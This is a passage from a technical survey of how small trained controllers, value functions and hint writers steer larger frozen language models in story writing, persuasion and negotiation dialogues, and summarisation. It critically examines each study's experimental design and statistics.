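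To compute rewards, the program picks one story from each group at random as a reference. Every other story earns 1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. If the judge were right 68.3% of the time, a story better than the reference would earn 0.683 − 0.317 = 0.37 on average. Random mistakes therefore slow training, but better stories still earn higher rewards on average. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. For example, if the judge favored long descriptions even when they didn't improve the story, training would produce more and more of them.

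Li, Lei and colleagues guarded against this by having people compare the finished stories on 300 new prompts.

| Trained model compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the conventional reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The trained model has roughly 600 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 that Alabdulkarim and colleagues found hard to control. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a large pretrained model's stories in ways that readers notice and like. The earlier method has carried over only loosely, because the reward, the algorithm and the aim have all changed since 2019.

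The results do not show how often the stories followed their outlines. The judge weighs adherence to the outline against everything else, so if an outline specifies a wedding, a well-written continuation without the wedding could beat a dull continuation that includes it. The human evaluation measured overall preference, coherence, creativity and engagement. Neither this study nor *Retell, Reward, Repeat* measures whether a story reaches a fixed final event.

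### A controller for suspense and humour

Instead of training the writer, Li and colleagues, in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a separate model to tell it how suspenseful or funny the next part of a story should be. A story continues in three steps:

1. The controller, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, reads the story so far and predicts a score from 0 to 100 for the next segment.
2. The writer, either GPT-5.5 or the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B, receives this target and writes six drafts of the segment.
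3. GPT-5.4-mini scores the drafts, and the program keeps the one closest to the target.

Li and colleagues trained the controller by supervised learning on human work, with no reward and no goal event. They collected 1,733 stories for suspense and 4,012 clips of stand-up comedy for humour, and held back 220 of the stories and 514 of the clips for testing. GPT-5.4-mini scored every segment, and the controller learned to predict the next score. The targets describe a trajectory, such as rising suspense followed by relief, but don't specify the events, so a low score for the last segment could fit a wedding or a funeral.

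This is still a useful test of whether a trained controller can guide a larger frozen model. The 2021 knowledge graph controller had worked only with two versions of the same small GPT-2, while this one works with two quite different writer models and was not trained on the output of either.

To measure success, Li and colleagues had each system complete a human story ten times from its opening. They compared each version's scores with those of the human original, segment by segment, and took the smallest average difference as the error. The full system reduced this error by 12% to 35% compared with the writer alone, depending on the writer and on whether the aim was suspense or humour.

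### How much six drafts contribute

The full system had six drafts per segment and the writer working alone had one, so some of the improvement comes from having more drafts to choose from. Another experiment separates the effect of choosing among drafts from that of telling the writer the target. In the "six drafts, target hidden" column, the program uses the controller's target to choose a draft, but the writer is never shown the target.

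| Aim | Writer | One draft, no target | One draft, target given | Six drafts, target hidden | Six drafts, target given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspense | Qwen3.5-27B | 8.29 | 9.25 | 7.40 | 7.32 |
| Suspense | GPT-5.5 | 7.32 | 6.94 | 6.51 | 6.14 |
| Humour | Qwen3.5-27B | 8.97 | 8.78 | 7.30 | 6.98 |
| Humour | GPT-5.5 | 14.94 | 13.16 | 11.52 | 9.73 |

Choosing among six drafts accounts for most of the improvement in all four cases. With six drafts, telling the writer the target reduces the error by a further 1% to 6% in three cases and by about 15% for humour with GPT-5.5, the only case where the extra reduction is statistically significant. With a single draft, telling Qwen the target made its suspense stories worse, though this could be chance. As with GPT-2's 25 candidates, much of the apparent control could come from selection. But here the trained controller contributes to selection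 by supplying the target that the program uses to choose.

How good the controller needs to be is another matter. Li and colleagues tested several ways of predicting the next suspense score in human stories:

| Method | Error of the closest of ten predictions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 2.49 |
| Network with 45,081 parameters that sees only scores and story length | 3.01 |
| Current score plus a randomly chosen change from another story | 4.76 |
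| GPT-5.5 with a prompt | 7.06 |

The tiny network gets none of the story's text as input, yet it performs fairly close to a model 600,000 times its size and far better than GPT-5.5. This may be partly because the measure keeps only the closest of ten predictions, which favours methods whose predictions vary. Even so, much of what the controller has learned seems to be how suspense usually rises and falls, which a very small network can also learn. Li and colleagues did not test the tiny network as the controller for a full story.

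### Why GPT-5.5 gained more

The full system reduced GPT-5.5's error by 16% for suspense and 35% for humour, compared with 12% and 22% for Qwen. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5.5's greater ability to follow instructions. The table supports this, since giving the target to the writer helped GPT-5.5 more than Qwen for both aims. A controller that works by giving instructions may therefore become more useful as the writer improves, even if the controller stays the same.

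GPT-5.5 also had more room to improve at comedy. Models without guidance tend to put a joke in nearly every segment, whereas comedians spend time setting up the next one. GPT-5.5, the stronger writer, gained more from the controller than Qwen did, but even with the controller and six drafts it was further from the human pattern (an error of 9.73) than Qwen was without help (8.97).

Stronger control did little harm to GPT-5.5's writing. Claude Opus 5, the judge, gave the model's guided and unguided stories almost the same coherence ratings. Qwen's ratings fell slightly, from 3.90 to 3.75 out of 5 for suspense and from 3.68 to 3.59 for humour. Fine-tuning Qwen directly on the human texts gave the lowest error of any method for suspense, at 5.50, but it reduced coherence much more, to 3.34 for suspense and 2.59 for humour.

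### Whether readers would notice

GPT-5.4-mini both chooses the drafts and measures the result, so the system may match that model's suspense scores more closely than readers' sense of suspense. Li and colleagues checked the model's scores against human judgments. When the scores of two continuations differed by more than 20 points, the majority of five readers matched the model's choice of which was closer to the human story in 82% of cases for suspense and 72% for humour. When the scores differed by less than 10 points, they were a poor guide to what readers felt. In 40% of the suspense segments they tested, the model's score was more than 20 points from the average human rating.

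The average improvements in the experiment were between 1 and 5 points. Differences of this size can still be real, because random scoring errors largely cancel out over hundreds of stories. A consistent bias in the scores would remain, and choosing the best of six drafts would favor drafts whose scores it inflated.

Human ratings of the finished stories would settle the matter, but Li and colleagues could collect them for only eight openings per aim. On a scale from 1 to 9, the guided system's error was lower than the unguided writer's for humour (0.95 compared with 1.44) and higher for suspense (1.10 compared with 0.92), but neither difference was significant. There is good evidence that the controller changes GPT-5.4-mini's scores, but very little evidence yet that it changes what people experience.

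### SWAG and preference training

SWAG, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses one model to guide another. Before each segment, the controller model picks an instruction from a fixed list, and the writer model carries it out. The controller learns first from examples and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues rebuilt SWAG with their own base models and tested it with and without the DPO stage. The entries are errors on the same scale as before, although the paper's suspense figures for GPT-5.5 and for unguided Qwen differ slightly between the two experiments.

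| System | Suspense, Qwen | Suspense, GPT-5.5 | Humour, Qwen | Humour, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 8.30 | 7.34 | 8.97 | 14.94 |
| SWAG without DPO | 9.94 | 8.57 | 10.77 | 16.08 |
| SWAG with DPO | 16.10 | 12.64 | 11.79 | 17.39 |
| Li and colleagues' system | 7.32 | 6.31 | 6.98 | 9.73 |

SWAG's instructions took the stories further from the human pattern, and DPO widened the gap in every case. For suspense, leaving out the DPO stage removed more than three-quarters of the extra error. Li and colleagues suggest that DPO may train the controller too hard on patterns of instruction-following, at the expense of a natural progression.

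But SWAG's preference training was meant to make stories more exciting, not to imitate the suspense of human stories, so a high error doesn't mean that it failed. Claude Opus 5 rated GPT-5.5's suspense stories as more engaging and more surprising when they were written with full SWAG than without guidance. The engagement ratings were 3.26 and 3.09, compared with 2.97 for the human originals. The training may have roughly achieved its purpose, and so moved the stories away from the way people usually write.

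### Whether a prompt can replace the controller

Li and colleagues also asked the writers directly for the pattern the controller was supposed to provide, telling them to let the suspense or humour rise and fall naturally, with quieter passages between the peaks. This instruction increased the average error for both writers and both aims. Adding a complete human-written story as an example made little difference to GPT-5.5's suspense stories and increased the average error in the other three cases.

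Reasoning before writing did not help GPT-5.5. It reduced Qwen's error for humour from 8.97 to 7.62, but used 51 times as many tokens. Using the controller's hidden target to choose among six drafts reduced the error to 7.30 and required about six times as much writing, plus running the controller and scoring the drafts. Some of Qwen's reasoning tokens were wasted, since much of its published reasoning was devoted to counting words and checking the output format, even when the prompt explicitly asked for varied suspense.

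These results concern an instruction that is easy to state but hard to carry out, because "rise and fall naturally" leaves the writer to decide when. The controller makes that decision and turns it into a specific number. With a planned ending, the user already knows that the couple should marry, so no model has to learn from thousands of stories how to choose the target.

The two kinds of control can work together. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a story about a worm that lives in an apple and waves to some toys every morning until one day it doesn't wave back. They added constraints that led three continuations to the same broad ending, in which the toys find the worm alive and the daily wave resumes. In one version, the danger seems to pass, but a hungry bird appears near the end and suspense jumps to 86. In another, suspense starts at 82 and mostly declines. Because these three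 are chosen examples, the goal rate for endings of this kind remains unknown.

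## Small value functions that guide a conversation to its goal

A program that writes a story controls every character, so if its goal is a wedding, it can write one. In a conversation, the goal event usually depends on someone else. For example, a persuader who asks for a donation needs the donor to decide to give. Searching 25 candidate sentences for a goal verb doesn't help here, because none of the persuader's sentences contains the donor's decision. To choose well among the candidates, the program has to predict how the donor would reply to each.

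The Q-function does this by averaging over them:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(u | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible replies u, and s′ is the conversation after each reply. Suppose that asking a doubtful donor directly for money makes them receptive 20% of the time, with an 80% chance of an eventual donation, and annoys them the rest of the time, with a 5% chance. The request has a value of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. Asking about their doubts instead makes them receptive half the time, with a 60% chance of a donation, and otherwise leaves a 10% chance. The question has a value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so it is the better move even though it doesn't ask for money.

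The persuader chooses the action a but doesn't control P(u | s, a), the distribution of the donor's replies. So even the best policy may have a low goal rate, and a policy that works on one kind of donor may fail on another.

### Learning from recorded conversations

Hong and colleagues use a small network to guide GPT-4's plans. They call it a natural language critic because GPT-4 receives the network's estimates attached to descriptions of possible futures.

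GPT-3.5 generated the training data for the persuasion task. With a simple prompt, it tried to persuade simulated donors to give Save the Children up to $2, and it raised an average of $0.21 per conversation over 2,500 conversations. The method needs data that covers a variety of strategies, including bad ones, but the persuaders don't have to be skilled.

Each training example consists of a state s, the persuader's thought a, the next state s′ and a goal g, which is a randomly chosen later state from the same conversation. A language model summarises each state, recording which strategies the persuader used and how the donor responded. GPT-3 then converts the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The network sees only these numbers. It has two hidden layers of 128 units each, and it learns by minimising two errors:

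L_Q = average of ( r(s, g) + γ · V(s′, g) − Q(s, a, g) )²

L_V = average of w · ( Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g) )²

The reward r(s, g) is 1 if s is the goal state and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The weight w is 0.8 when Q is greater than V and 0.2 when Q is smaller. This weighting pulls V toward the Q-values of the better thoughts in the data. For example, if two equally common thoughts have Q-values of 0.2 and 0.6, V settles at 0.52 instead of their average of 0.4.

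The approach is a version of implicit Q-learning, which learns from a fixed set of records. Ordinary Q-learning would take a maximum over countless thoughts that GPT-3.5 never generated. This approach replaces that maximum with the value function V, which depends only on thoughts in the records.

If every goal is a later state from the same conversation, as described, the network trains only on goals that the conversation reached. With discounting over at most ten turns, it would learn values of about 0.9 or more and have no examples from which to learn that an outcome is unlikely. The published estimates go as low as 0.08, so the actual program probably did more, such as adding goals from other conversations.

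### One turn of persuasion

A published example shows how the estimates enter a conversation:

1. The donor knows the charity but has refused to help and called donations a waste of money. A language model summarises the conversation so far.
2. GPT-4 plans to describe the charity's accomplishments, so that the donor will see it more favourably.
3. A language model proposes four possible futures, two good and two bad. In one, the donor becomes intrigued and wants to learn more. In another, the donor remains unconvinced and gives nothing.
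4. The network estimates the chance of each future under this plan. It gives 0.11 for the intrigued donor and 0.58 for the unconvinced one. The two don't add up to 1 because the donor could also respond in other ways.
5. GPT-4 receives the futures and estimates as text. The prompt asks whether the plan will succeed and, if not, why it might fail and what to do instead. GPT-4 now plans to address the donor's scepticism with financial reports or endorsements from third parties.
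6. GPT-4 writes its reply according to the new plan.

The method keeps GPT-4 frozen, so it works with models available only through an API. Hong and colleagues give no estimates for the revised plan, so the example doesn't show whether the donor's predicted response improved.

### Scores, costs and a comparison with fine-tuned GPT-2

They tested the method on two tasks besides persuasion. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that meets a customer's requirements. In Avalon, a five-player game with hidden roles, it plays Merlin, who knows which players are evil and has to guide the good ones without revealing his identity. Each task had its own critic and recorded data.

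Most of the competing methods also use GPT-4. ReAct has GPT-4 write a thought before each action, and LATS searches a tree of simulated futures. ArCHer instead trains GPT-2 directly with reinforcement learning over several turns. Its offline version learned from the recorded data, and its online version also learned from attempting the task. Each figure comes from 100 test runs.

| System | Model that acts | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
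|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArCHer, offline | GPT-2 | 28% | 18% | $0.31 |
| ArCHer, online | GPT-2 | 32% | 19% | $0.36 |
| ReAct | GPT-4 | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| LATS, 5 simulations | GPT-4 | 28% | 22% | $0.52 |
| LATS, 30 simulations | GPT-4 | 44% | 38% | $0.78 |
| Natural language critic | GPT-4 | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

The critic raised the odds of winning Avalon by a factor of 3.3 compared with ReAct. Search methods designed for a single task came closer to the critic. Agent Q matched the critic's 48% in WebShop, and Strategist won 42% of its Avalon games, a difference from the critic's win rate that could easily be chance. But Agent Q took 46 seconds per decision and Strategist took 62, while the critic's system took 5 seconds in WebShop and 6 in Avalon.

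These results do not show that guiding a large model works better than training one. ArCHer's GPT-2 often gave nonsensical or off-topic replies. Hong and colleagues attribute its low scores to the weaker model and acknowledge that using different models limits their comparison. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model, for example by using the critic with a GPT-2 that ArCHer had not trained. Direct training does seem to have helped GPT-2. When trained offline, it raised $0.31 per conversation, about 50% more than GPT-3.5 had raised in the training conversations.

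The persuasion critic was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and then guided GPT-4, which is an encouraging sign that a controller can transfer between models. But the experiment tested the critic with only one frozen model, so we can't tell whether a critic becomes more or less useful as the model it guides gets larger.

### How much the trained network contributes

Removing parts of the method lowered the scores sharply. When the network gave GPT-4 a single estimate of success instead of estimates for several futures, donations fell to $0.53, no better than ReAct. When GPT-4 wrote five thoughts and chose one, with no chance to revise it after reading the critic's feedback, donations averaged $0.61. Hong and colleagues conclude that the descriptions of futures and the revision step are both essential.

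Neither variant tests whether the estimates matter. A test would keep the four futures and the revision but shuffle the numbers or leave them out. GPT-4 might improve a plan just by imagining two ways it could go wrong. In the published example, the donor had just called donations a waste of money, so GPT-4 could have addressed this without knowing that the chance of failure was 0.58. The prompt also describes the estimates as coming from a critic "trained on lots of data", which might encourage GPT-4 to reconsider whatever the numbers are.

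Changing how a model issues its moves can also affect performance on this kind of task. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) had two models make their dialogue moves as tool calls, the format models normally use to operate software, and receive the other party's replies as tool results. Donations and buyers' margins in negotiation improved for both models. An experiment that shuffled the critic's estimates would separate this kind of improvement from any due to what the critic has learned.

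### Choosing from a list of moves

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) gave the value function a more direct role. The system resembles KG-DQN, the earlier network that selected among GPT-2's sentences, but it selects a type of conversational move instead of a sentence. For emotional support, it chooses from eight types, including asking a question, reflecting the patient's feelings and offering suggestions.

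At each turn, a frozen language model reads the conversation and picks the four most suitable moves. BERT, an older language model that is also frozen, converts the conversation and each move into numbers, from which a three-layer network computes a Q-value for each move. The first language model then writes a reply using the move with the highest Q-value. In a separate prompt, it also guesses the user's emotions, and this guess becomes part of the state.

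The Q-network learns online from about a thousand practice conversations in which a language model plays the user. A language model also acts as judge and supplies the reward. For emotional support, the reward is −1 if the patient feels worse, −0.5 if they feel the same, 0.5 if they feel better and 1 if their problem is solved. For negotiation, the reward depends on the price. Since most turns earn some reward, the network can learn from them before the conversation ends.

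Rakib and colleagues tested the system with three language models, with and without reinforcement learning. A conversation had to reach its goal within eight turns.

| Task | Language model | Success without → with | Turns without → with | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Qwen 1.8B | 77.5% → 92.7% | 4.69 → 2.78 | 1.3 |
| Negotiation | Vicuna 13B | 75.6% → 94.2% | 5.13 → 2.93 | 1.6 |
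| Negotiation | Qwen2.5 14B | 87.5% → 97.5% | 3.64 → 2.32 | 1.7 |
| Emotional support | Qwen 1.8B | 89.2% → 98.1% | 4.04 → 2.49 | 1.8 |
| Emotional support | Vicuna 13B | 87.5% → 96.5% | 4.13 → 2.70 | 1.4 |
| Emotional support | Qwen2.5 14B | 94.0% → 98.8% | 3.53 → 2.31 | 1.6 |

In a third task, teaching Italian translation, success rates with reinforcement learning rounded to 99% or more for all three models. In the task of persuading people to donate, the full system succeeded 81% of the time with Vicuna 13B, 88% with Qwen 1.8B and 91% with Qwen2.5 14B.

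The gains in log-odds are about as large for the 1.8-billion-parameter model as for the two models more than seven times its size. This suggests that the method for building a controller works at both sizes, but the same model plays the helper, the user and the judge. Replacing Qwen 1.8B with Qwen2.5 14B therefore changes the simulated patient and the judge of the patient's improvement as well as the helper. Qwen 1.8B succeeds at persuasion more often than Vicuna 13B, which could mean that it is a better persuader or that it plays a more generous donor.

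Rakib and colleagues report that the judge sometimes ended emotional-support conversations too early, which would raise the success rate and reduce the number of turns. It also sometimes let tutoring conversations continue after the student had succeeded.

DialogXpert had a smaller advantage over PPDPP, which trains a small language model to choose the moves, when people judged the replies than it had in simulated conversations. Vicuna 13B wrote the replies for both systems. In simulation, emotional support succeeded 97% of the time with DialogXpert and 85% with PPDPP. Across 20 examples, four annotators preferred DialogXpert's replies overall in 51% of comparisons and PPDPP's in 41%. For tutoring, the simulated success rates were 99% and 84%, but the annotators were almost evenly split, at 40% and 38%.

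It is also unclear how often the Q-network made the choice. According to the results captions, the program explored at random on half of all turns, while the appendix describes exploration falling from 100% to 10% during training. Exploring half the time gave better results than exploring a quarter of the time. If those rates applied to the test conversations, this is strange, because accurate Q-values should work best when the program always follows them.

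### Searching without a trained network

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, dispensed with the value network altogether. Their method, NRPA-GD, plans by having a language model play out whole conversations as both parties. It starts with equal weights for all the moves on a list, simulates a conversation and records its score. A success earns 1 minus 0.001 for each turn. After each simulation, the program adjusts the weights toward the moves in the best conversation so far. If P(a) is the current probability of a move in that conversation, its weight changes by

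α · ( 1 − P(a) )

and the weight of every other move a′ falls by α · P(a′). With eight equally likely moves and α = 1, the favoured move gains 0.875 and the others lose 0.125 each. Its probability rises from 12.5% to 28% in a single update.

This update goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE update after a reward, but it changes eight numbers instead of a neural network. The program learns during planning and can then discard what it learned. At level 1, it runs up to ten simulated conversations. At level 2, it runs level 1 up to ten times, passing the adjusted weights from one round to the next, for a total of up to 100 simulated conversations.

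With ChatGPT as the language model, both levels of NRPA-GD succeeded in every test conversation for negotiation, emotional support and tutoring. The best versions of DPDP, a planner that combines a trained policy with search, reached 97%, 99% and 98%. Level 2 of NRPA-GD averaged 1.03 turns in tutoring, so the student nearly always produced the right translation after a single hint. The student was a language model that already knew Italian and had instructions to forget the answer.

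A perfect success rate is less surprising when the planner can try many conversations. With an ordinary prompt, the model succeeded in 38% of negotiations. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.617¹⁰), without adjusting the weights. The program may stop before its tenth attempt, which lowers this figure, but level 2 allows many more. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they scored the best simulated conversation or ran a new one after planning. Scoring the best simulation would be best-of-N selection on whole conversations, which can't be done with a real person.

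The paper's most striking claim is that Qwen3-0.6B, with only 0.6 billion parameters, outperformed ChatGPT and trained policies on two of the three tasks. In negotiation, it succeeded 99% of the time at level 1 and always at level 2. The average price at level 2 was 63% of the way from the seller's target to the buyer's, compared with 41% for DPDP's trained policy without search. If the seller wanted $100 and the buyer $60, the buyer would pay about $75 instead of $84. In emotional support, however, the small model couldn't complete the task within the turn limit.

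The small model seems to have played both buyer and seller, so its success does not show that it could bargain with a stronger opponent. The tutoring results are open to the same doubt. Qwen3-0.6B needed 1.08 turns at level 2, while the much more capable GPT-4o-mini needed 1.76, plausibly because the smaller model is an easier student or a more lenient judge.

Planning is also slow. For persuasion, Wang and colleagues report run times of 239 seconds at level 1 and 1,039 seconds at level 2, but not how much of a conversation these times cover. As judge, ChatGPT chose the planned replies over its own unplanned ones 69% of the time at level 1 and 77% at level 2. The human evaluation compared only the two levels with each other, so it doesn't show whether people prefer either one to a trained policy.

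### Can a value function learned offline be trusted?

A network trained on old conversations avoids this problem, but its estimates may be unreliable for plans that those conversations do not contain. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grounded in Reality* that this makes offline value functions a poor fit for open-ended dialogue. The possible conversations and replies are endless, so the network must often estimate values for ones that were not in its training data. It can mistakenly give a bad reply a very high value. Q-learning then uses that value as a target for earlier turns, which spreads the error and may prevent training from converging.

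The training method of Hong and colleagues avoids much of this problem. Its learning targets do not require searching all possible thoughts for the one with the highest value, so the network has far less opportunity to reinforce its own overestimates. This protection comes from implicit Q-learning and would apply even without the summaries and embeddings.

The summaries and embeddings also help by making new situations look more like old ones. A plan to share financial accounts may have an embedding close to that of a plan to cite an independent audit, so experience with one can inform the estimate for the other. But "mention that most people donate" and "mention that few people donate" could also have close embeddings because their wording is similar, even though they can have opposite effects on donors. A summary may also leave out sarcasm that showed a donor's apparent interest was insincere.

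The embeddings and summaries reduce the problem but don't remove it, because when the system is in use, GPT-4 generates new plans and a language model generates new futures, so the network still has to extrapolate. It helps that GPT-4 considers only a few plans. Searching thousands for the highest value would be much more likely to turn up one that the network overrated.

A direct test would compare the network's estimates with what happens in new conversations. About 60% of the futures it estimates to be 60% likely should come true. Hong and colleagues publish no such comparison. Wei and colleagues did not train an offline value function to show that it fails, but relied on argument and earlier work.

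Instead, they trained a model to ask medical questions using only what happened next in real conversations. At each turn of a recorded consultation, a language model lists the important information that the pharmacist went on to obtain. The reward is

R = Rₛ · ( 1 + β · Rₐ )

plus a small term for format and length. Rₛ is 1 if the model correctly decides whether to continue or stop, and 0 otherwise. Rₐ is 1 for a question that precisely targets a missing piece of information, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise one and 0 for an irrelevant one. A good question asked after the consultation should have ended therefore earns nothing. This gives a reward at every turn without estimating a long-term value, but it assumes that the expert was pursuing the right information.

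Training on 1,600 consultations raised the share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 37% for a 32-billion-parameter one. With over 100 times as much data in a commercial service, the larger model did better. In a four-week live test, it obtained complete information in 93% of conversations. Conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as they had historically in a similar service staffed by people, but the comparison was not randomised, and a purchase doesn't show that the patient received the right medicine.

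DialogXpert deals with unreliable estimates by collecting new conversations. If the Q-network overrates a move, the program will try that move and use the result to correct the value. This is practical because the program chooses from a short list of moves. The drawback is that it needs a conversation partner to practise with, and DialogXpert uses a language model for this.

### Simulated users

Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the donor because real people's donations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the conversation. They told it to be sceptical so that persuasion would take some skill. But the same model also played the donors in the training data, so the critic may have learned what works on GPT-3.5 playing a sceptic. The $0.87 average is evidence that the method can influence this simulated donor, but only weak evidence that it can influence people. The other players in Avalon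 also used GPT-3.5 for their discussions. WebShop depends much less on simulated behaviour, since a product either meets the requirements or doesn't, so the increase there from 27% to 48% is the best evidence that the method improves planning.

Simulated users limit the other two systems more. In DialogXpert, the same model plays the user and judges success during both training and testing. In NRPA-GD, the planner can run simulations against the same model it will face. A human seller or a different model might reject an offer that worked in every simulation, and the planner would have to plan again from that reply.

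*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service systems. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback than the real participants. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so replacing GPT-3.5 with a newer model would not necessarily make a simulated donor more realistic. The tasks did not involve persuasion, but the same bias in a simulated patient or judge would inflate success rates.

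Simulation also allows rewards that have no human equivalent. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes in a simulated listener's beliefs by taking three measurements from its internal scores after every turn. These measurements give the persuader frequent rewards without a separate judge, but their usefulness depends on how realistic the listener is.

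A trial with real donors would not have to be very large. Donations between $0 and $2 have a standard deviation of at most $1, so about 145 people per group would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the $0.33 difference that the critic made with GPT-3.5. If the effect on people were half as large, about 580 per group would be enough. A third group, in which GPT-4 received shuffled estimates, would show whether the small network itself was responsible for any effect.

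## Small models trained to write hints for larger ones

The value functions that guided GPT-4 and the dialogue planners produced numbers. A small model can also guide a larger one by writing text, such as keywords or advice, which a program adds to the larger model's prompt. The larger model then writes the output, a reward function scores it, and reinforcement learning updates only the small model.

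Write x for the task, z for the hint and y for the larger model's output. The probability of a particular hint followed by a particular output is

π(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where π is the small model's policy and P is the frozen model. The small model's weights affect only the first factor, so the REINFORCE update for a hint is proportional to (R − b) · ∇ log π(z | x). Training needs the score of y but not the frozen model's weights or probabilities. The small model doesn't have to be good at the task itself, but a wrong hint can make a good model worse.

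### Keyword hints for ChatGPT

Li, Peng and colleagues developed an early version of this design in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023). Their main hint writer was a version of T5 with about 750 million parameters, and the models it guided included gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. Both models are now several generations old. For news summaries, the hint was a list of keywords.

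T5 first learned through supervised learning to list keywords for an article. A program made the training lists by extracting keywords from each article and keeping those that also appeared in a human-written reference summary. In the reinforcement learning stage, ChatGPT wrote four summaries for each list T5 produced, and the reward included their average ROUGE score, which measures the overlap in wording with the reference. The reward also added 1 for each keyword found in the reference and subtracted 0.2 for each of the others. On its own, this keyword reward favored adding any keyword with more than a one-in-six chance of appearing in the reference. A KL penalty kept T5 close to the supervised model.

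One article describes how Vlad Tarasov filmed himself skiing down a heap of filthy snow that Boston had dumped in its Seaport District. The reference summary covers the video, the rubbish in the snow and Tarasov's remark that the experience was "surreal".

| T5's training | Keywords | Emphasis of ChatGPT's summary | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | – | The skier and the rubbish in the snow | 37.58 |
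| Supervised | Vlad Tarasov; 65 inches; Boston; Seaport District; the city; $30 an hour; volunteers | The skier, the snowfall and the paid volunteers | 46.91 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Vlad Tarasov; ski; Boston; large snow farm; Seaport District; surreal; video; filthy; snowfall | The skier, the video and the surreal experience | 71.25 |

The average gain was much smaller, at one to two points on ROUGE and similar measures. GPT-4 also judged which summary in each of 500 pairs was closer to the reference. It chose the guided summary 255 times and the unguided one 222 times, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14 in a sign test).

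Hints made more difference when ChatGPT acted as a booking assistant for restaurants, hotels and trains. Each hint told ChatGPT what its next reply should do, such as give the number of available restaurants and ask about the type of food. Without hints, ChatGPT provided everything the user had asked for in 44% of dialogues. Supervised training of the small model on 80 dialogues raised this to 67%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82%, although the reward was based only on how similar each reply was to the recorded one.

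### Training with the larger model in the loop

Li and colleagues trained T5 on the scores of ChatGPT's outputs and then tested it with ChatGPT. This kind of experiment can show that a small controller learns to guide one particular large model. Testing whether control transfers across model sizes would require training the controller only with small models and then using it with a larger one. That would also save money, because the large model would generate no text during training.

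In *WST* (weak-to-strong transfer), Ge, Li and Huang (2025) again used the larger model during training. They call the small instruction writer the teacher and the larger model the student. For mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher wrote instructions for a 7-billion-parameter student. For helpful and harmless replies, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student again had 7 billion. They also tried Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as students, but don't say whether they trained a new teacher for each.

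The teacher's reward is

r = (average score with the instruction) − s

where s is the student's average score over ten attempts without any instruction. A positive reward therefore means that the instruction helped. But subtracting s should not affect training, because the algorithm, GRPO, already uses a group mean as its baseline. If the student is right 40% of the time alone, 70% with one instruction and 30% with another, the two rewards are 0.3 and −0.1. They lie 0.2 above and below their average, exactly as 0.7 and 0.3 do.

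Ge and colleagues report relative gains of 98% on the mathematics test MATH-500, 45% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 134% on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness. An accuracy that rises by 98% can't have started above 50.5%, so the MATH-500 gain must be measured from a low starting point. The 134% is harder to interpret because it is based on reward model scores, which have no natural zero. A rise from 0.5 to 1.17 is a gain of 134%, but if every score were 2 points higher, the same rise would be a gain of 27%.

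The conclusion of *WST* also claims better results than models "more than 100 times larger". Those models were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote competing instructions without being trained for the task. Llama 70B is 140 times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher but only about 47 times the size of the mathematics teacher, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini. The students were only about 5 to 16 times larger than their teachers. The comparison supports the view that general problem-solving ability is a poor substitute for training on the student's results. GPT-4o mini's instructions slightly lowered the student's scores on two of the three tests.

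*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared training a hint writer with training the larger model itself, but only for one larger model, Qwen2.5 7B. The task was to translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. Without either kind of training, Qwen scored 31.2 out of 100 for similarity to the correct translation. Direct reinforcement learning raised the score to 42.4. Advice from a trained 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 39.0, about 70% of the gain from direct training.

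In tasks with many steps, sparse rewards don't show which piece of advice was at fault. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model review imperfect attempts and propose corrections to the advice. The 8-billion-parameter advisor then calculated how probable the larger model's recorded response was with and without the original advice. If the two probabilities were close, the advice had probably made little difference, and the researchers usually dropped the correction from training. In tests with Gemini and Claude, this method scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher on one set of tool-using tasks than reinforcement learning on the final score alone.

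### Changing the partner after training

Asawa and colleagues used small Qwen models as advisors. They trained most of the advisors with cheap models, then tested them with more capable ones without further training. They estimated that training directly with a frontier model would take 32,000 calls and cost thousands of dollars for a single task.

| Task | Training partner | Without → with advice | New partner | Without → with advice |
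|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% → 85.6% |
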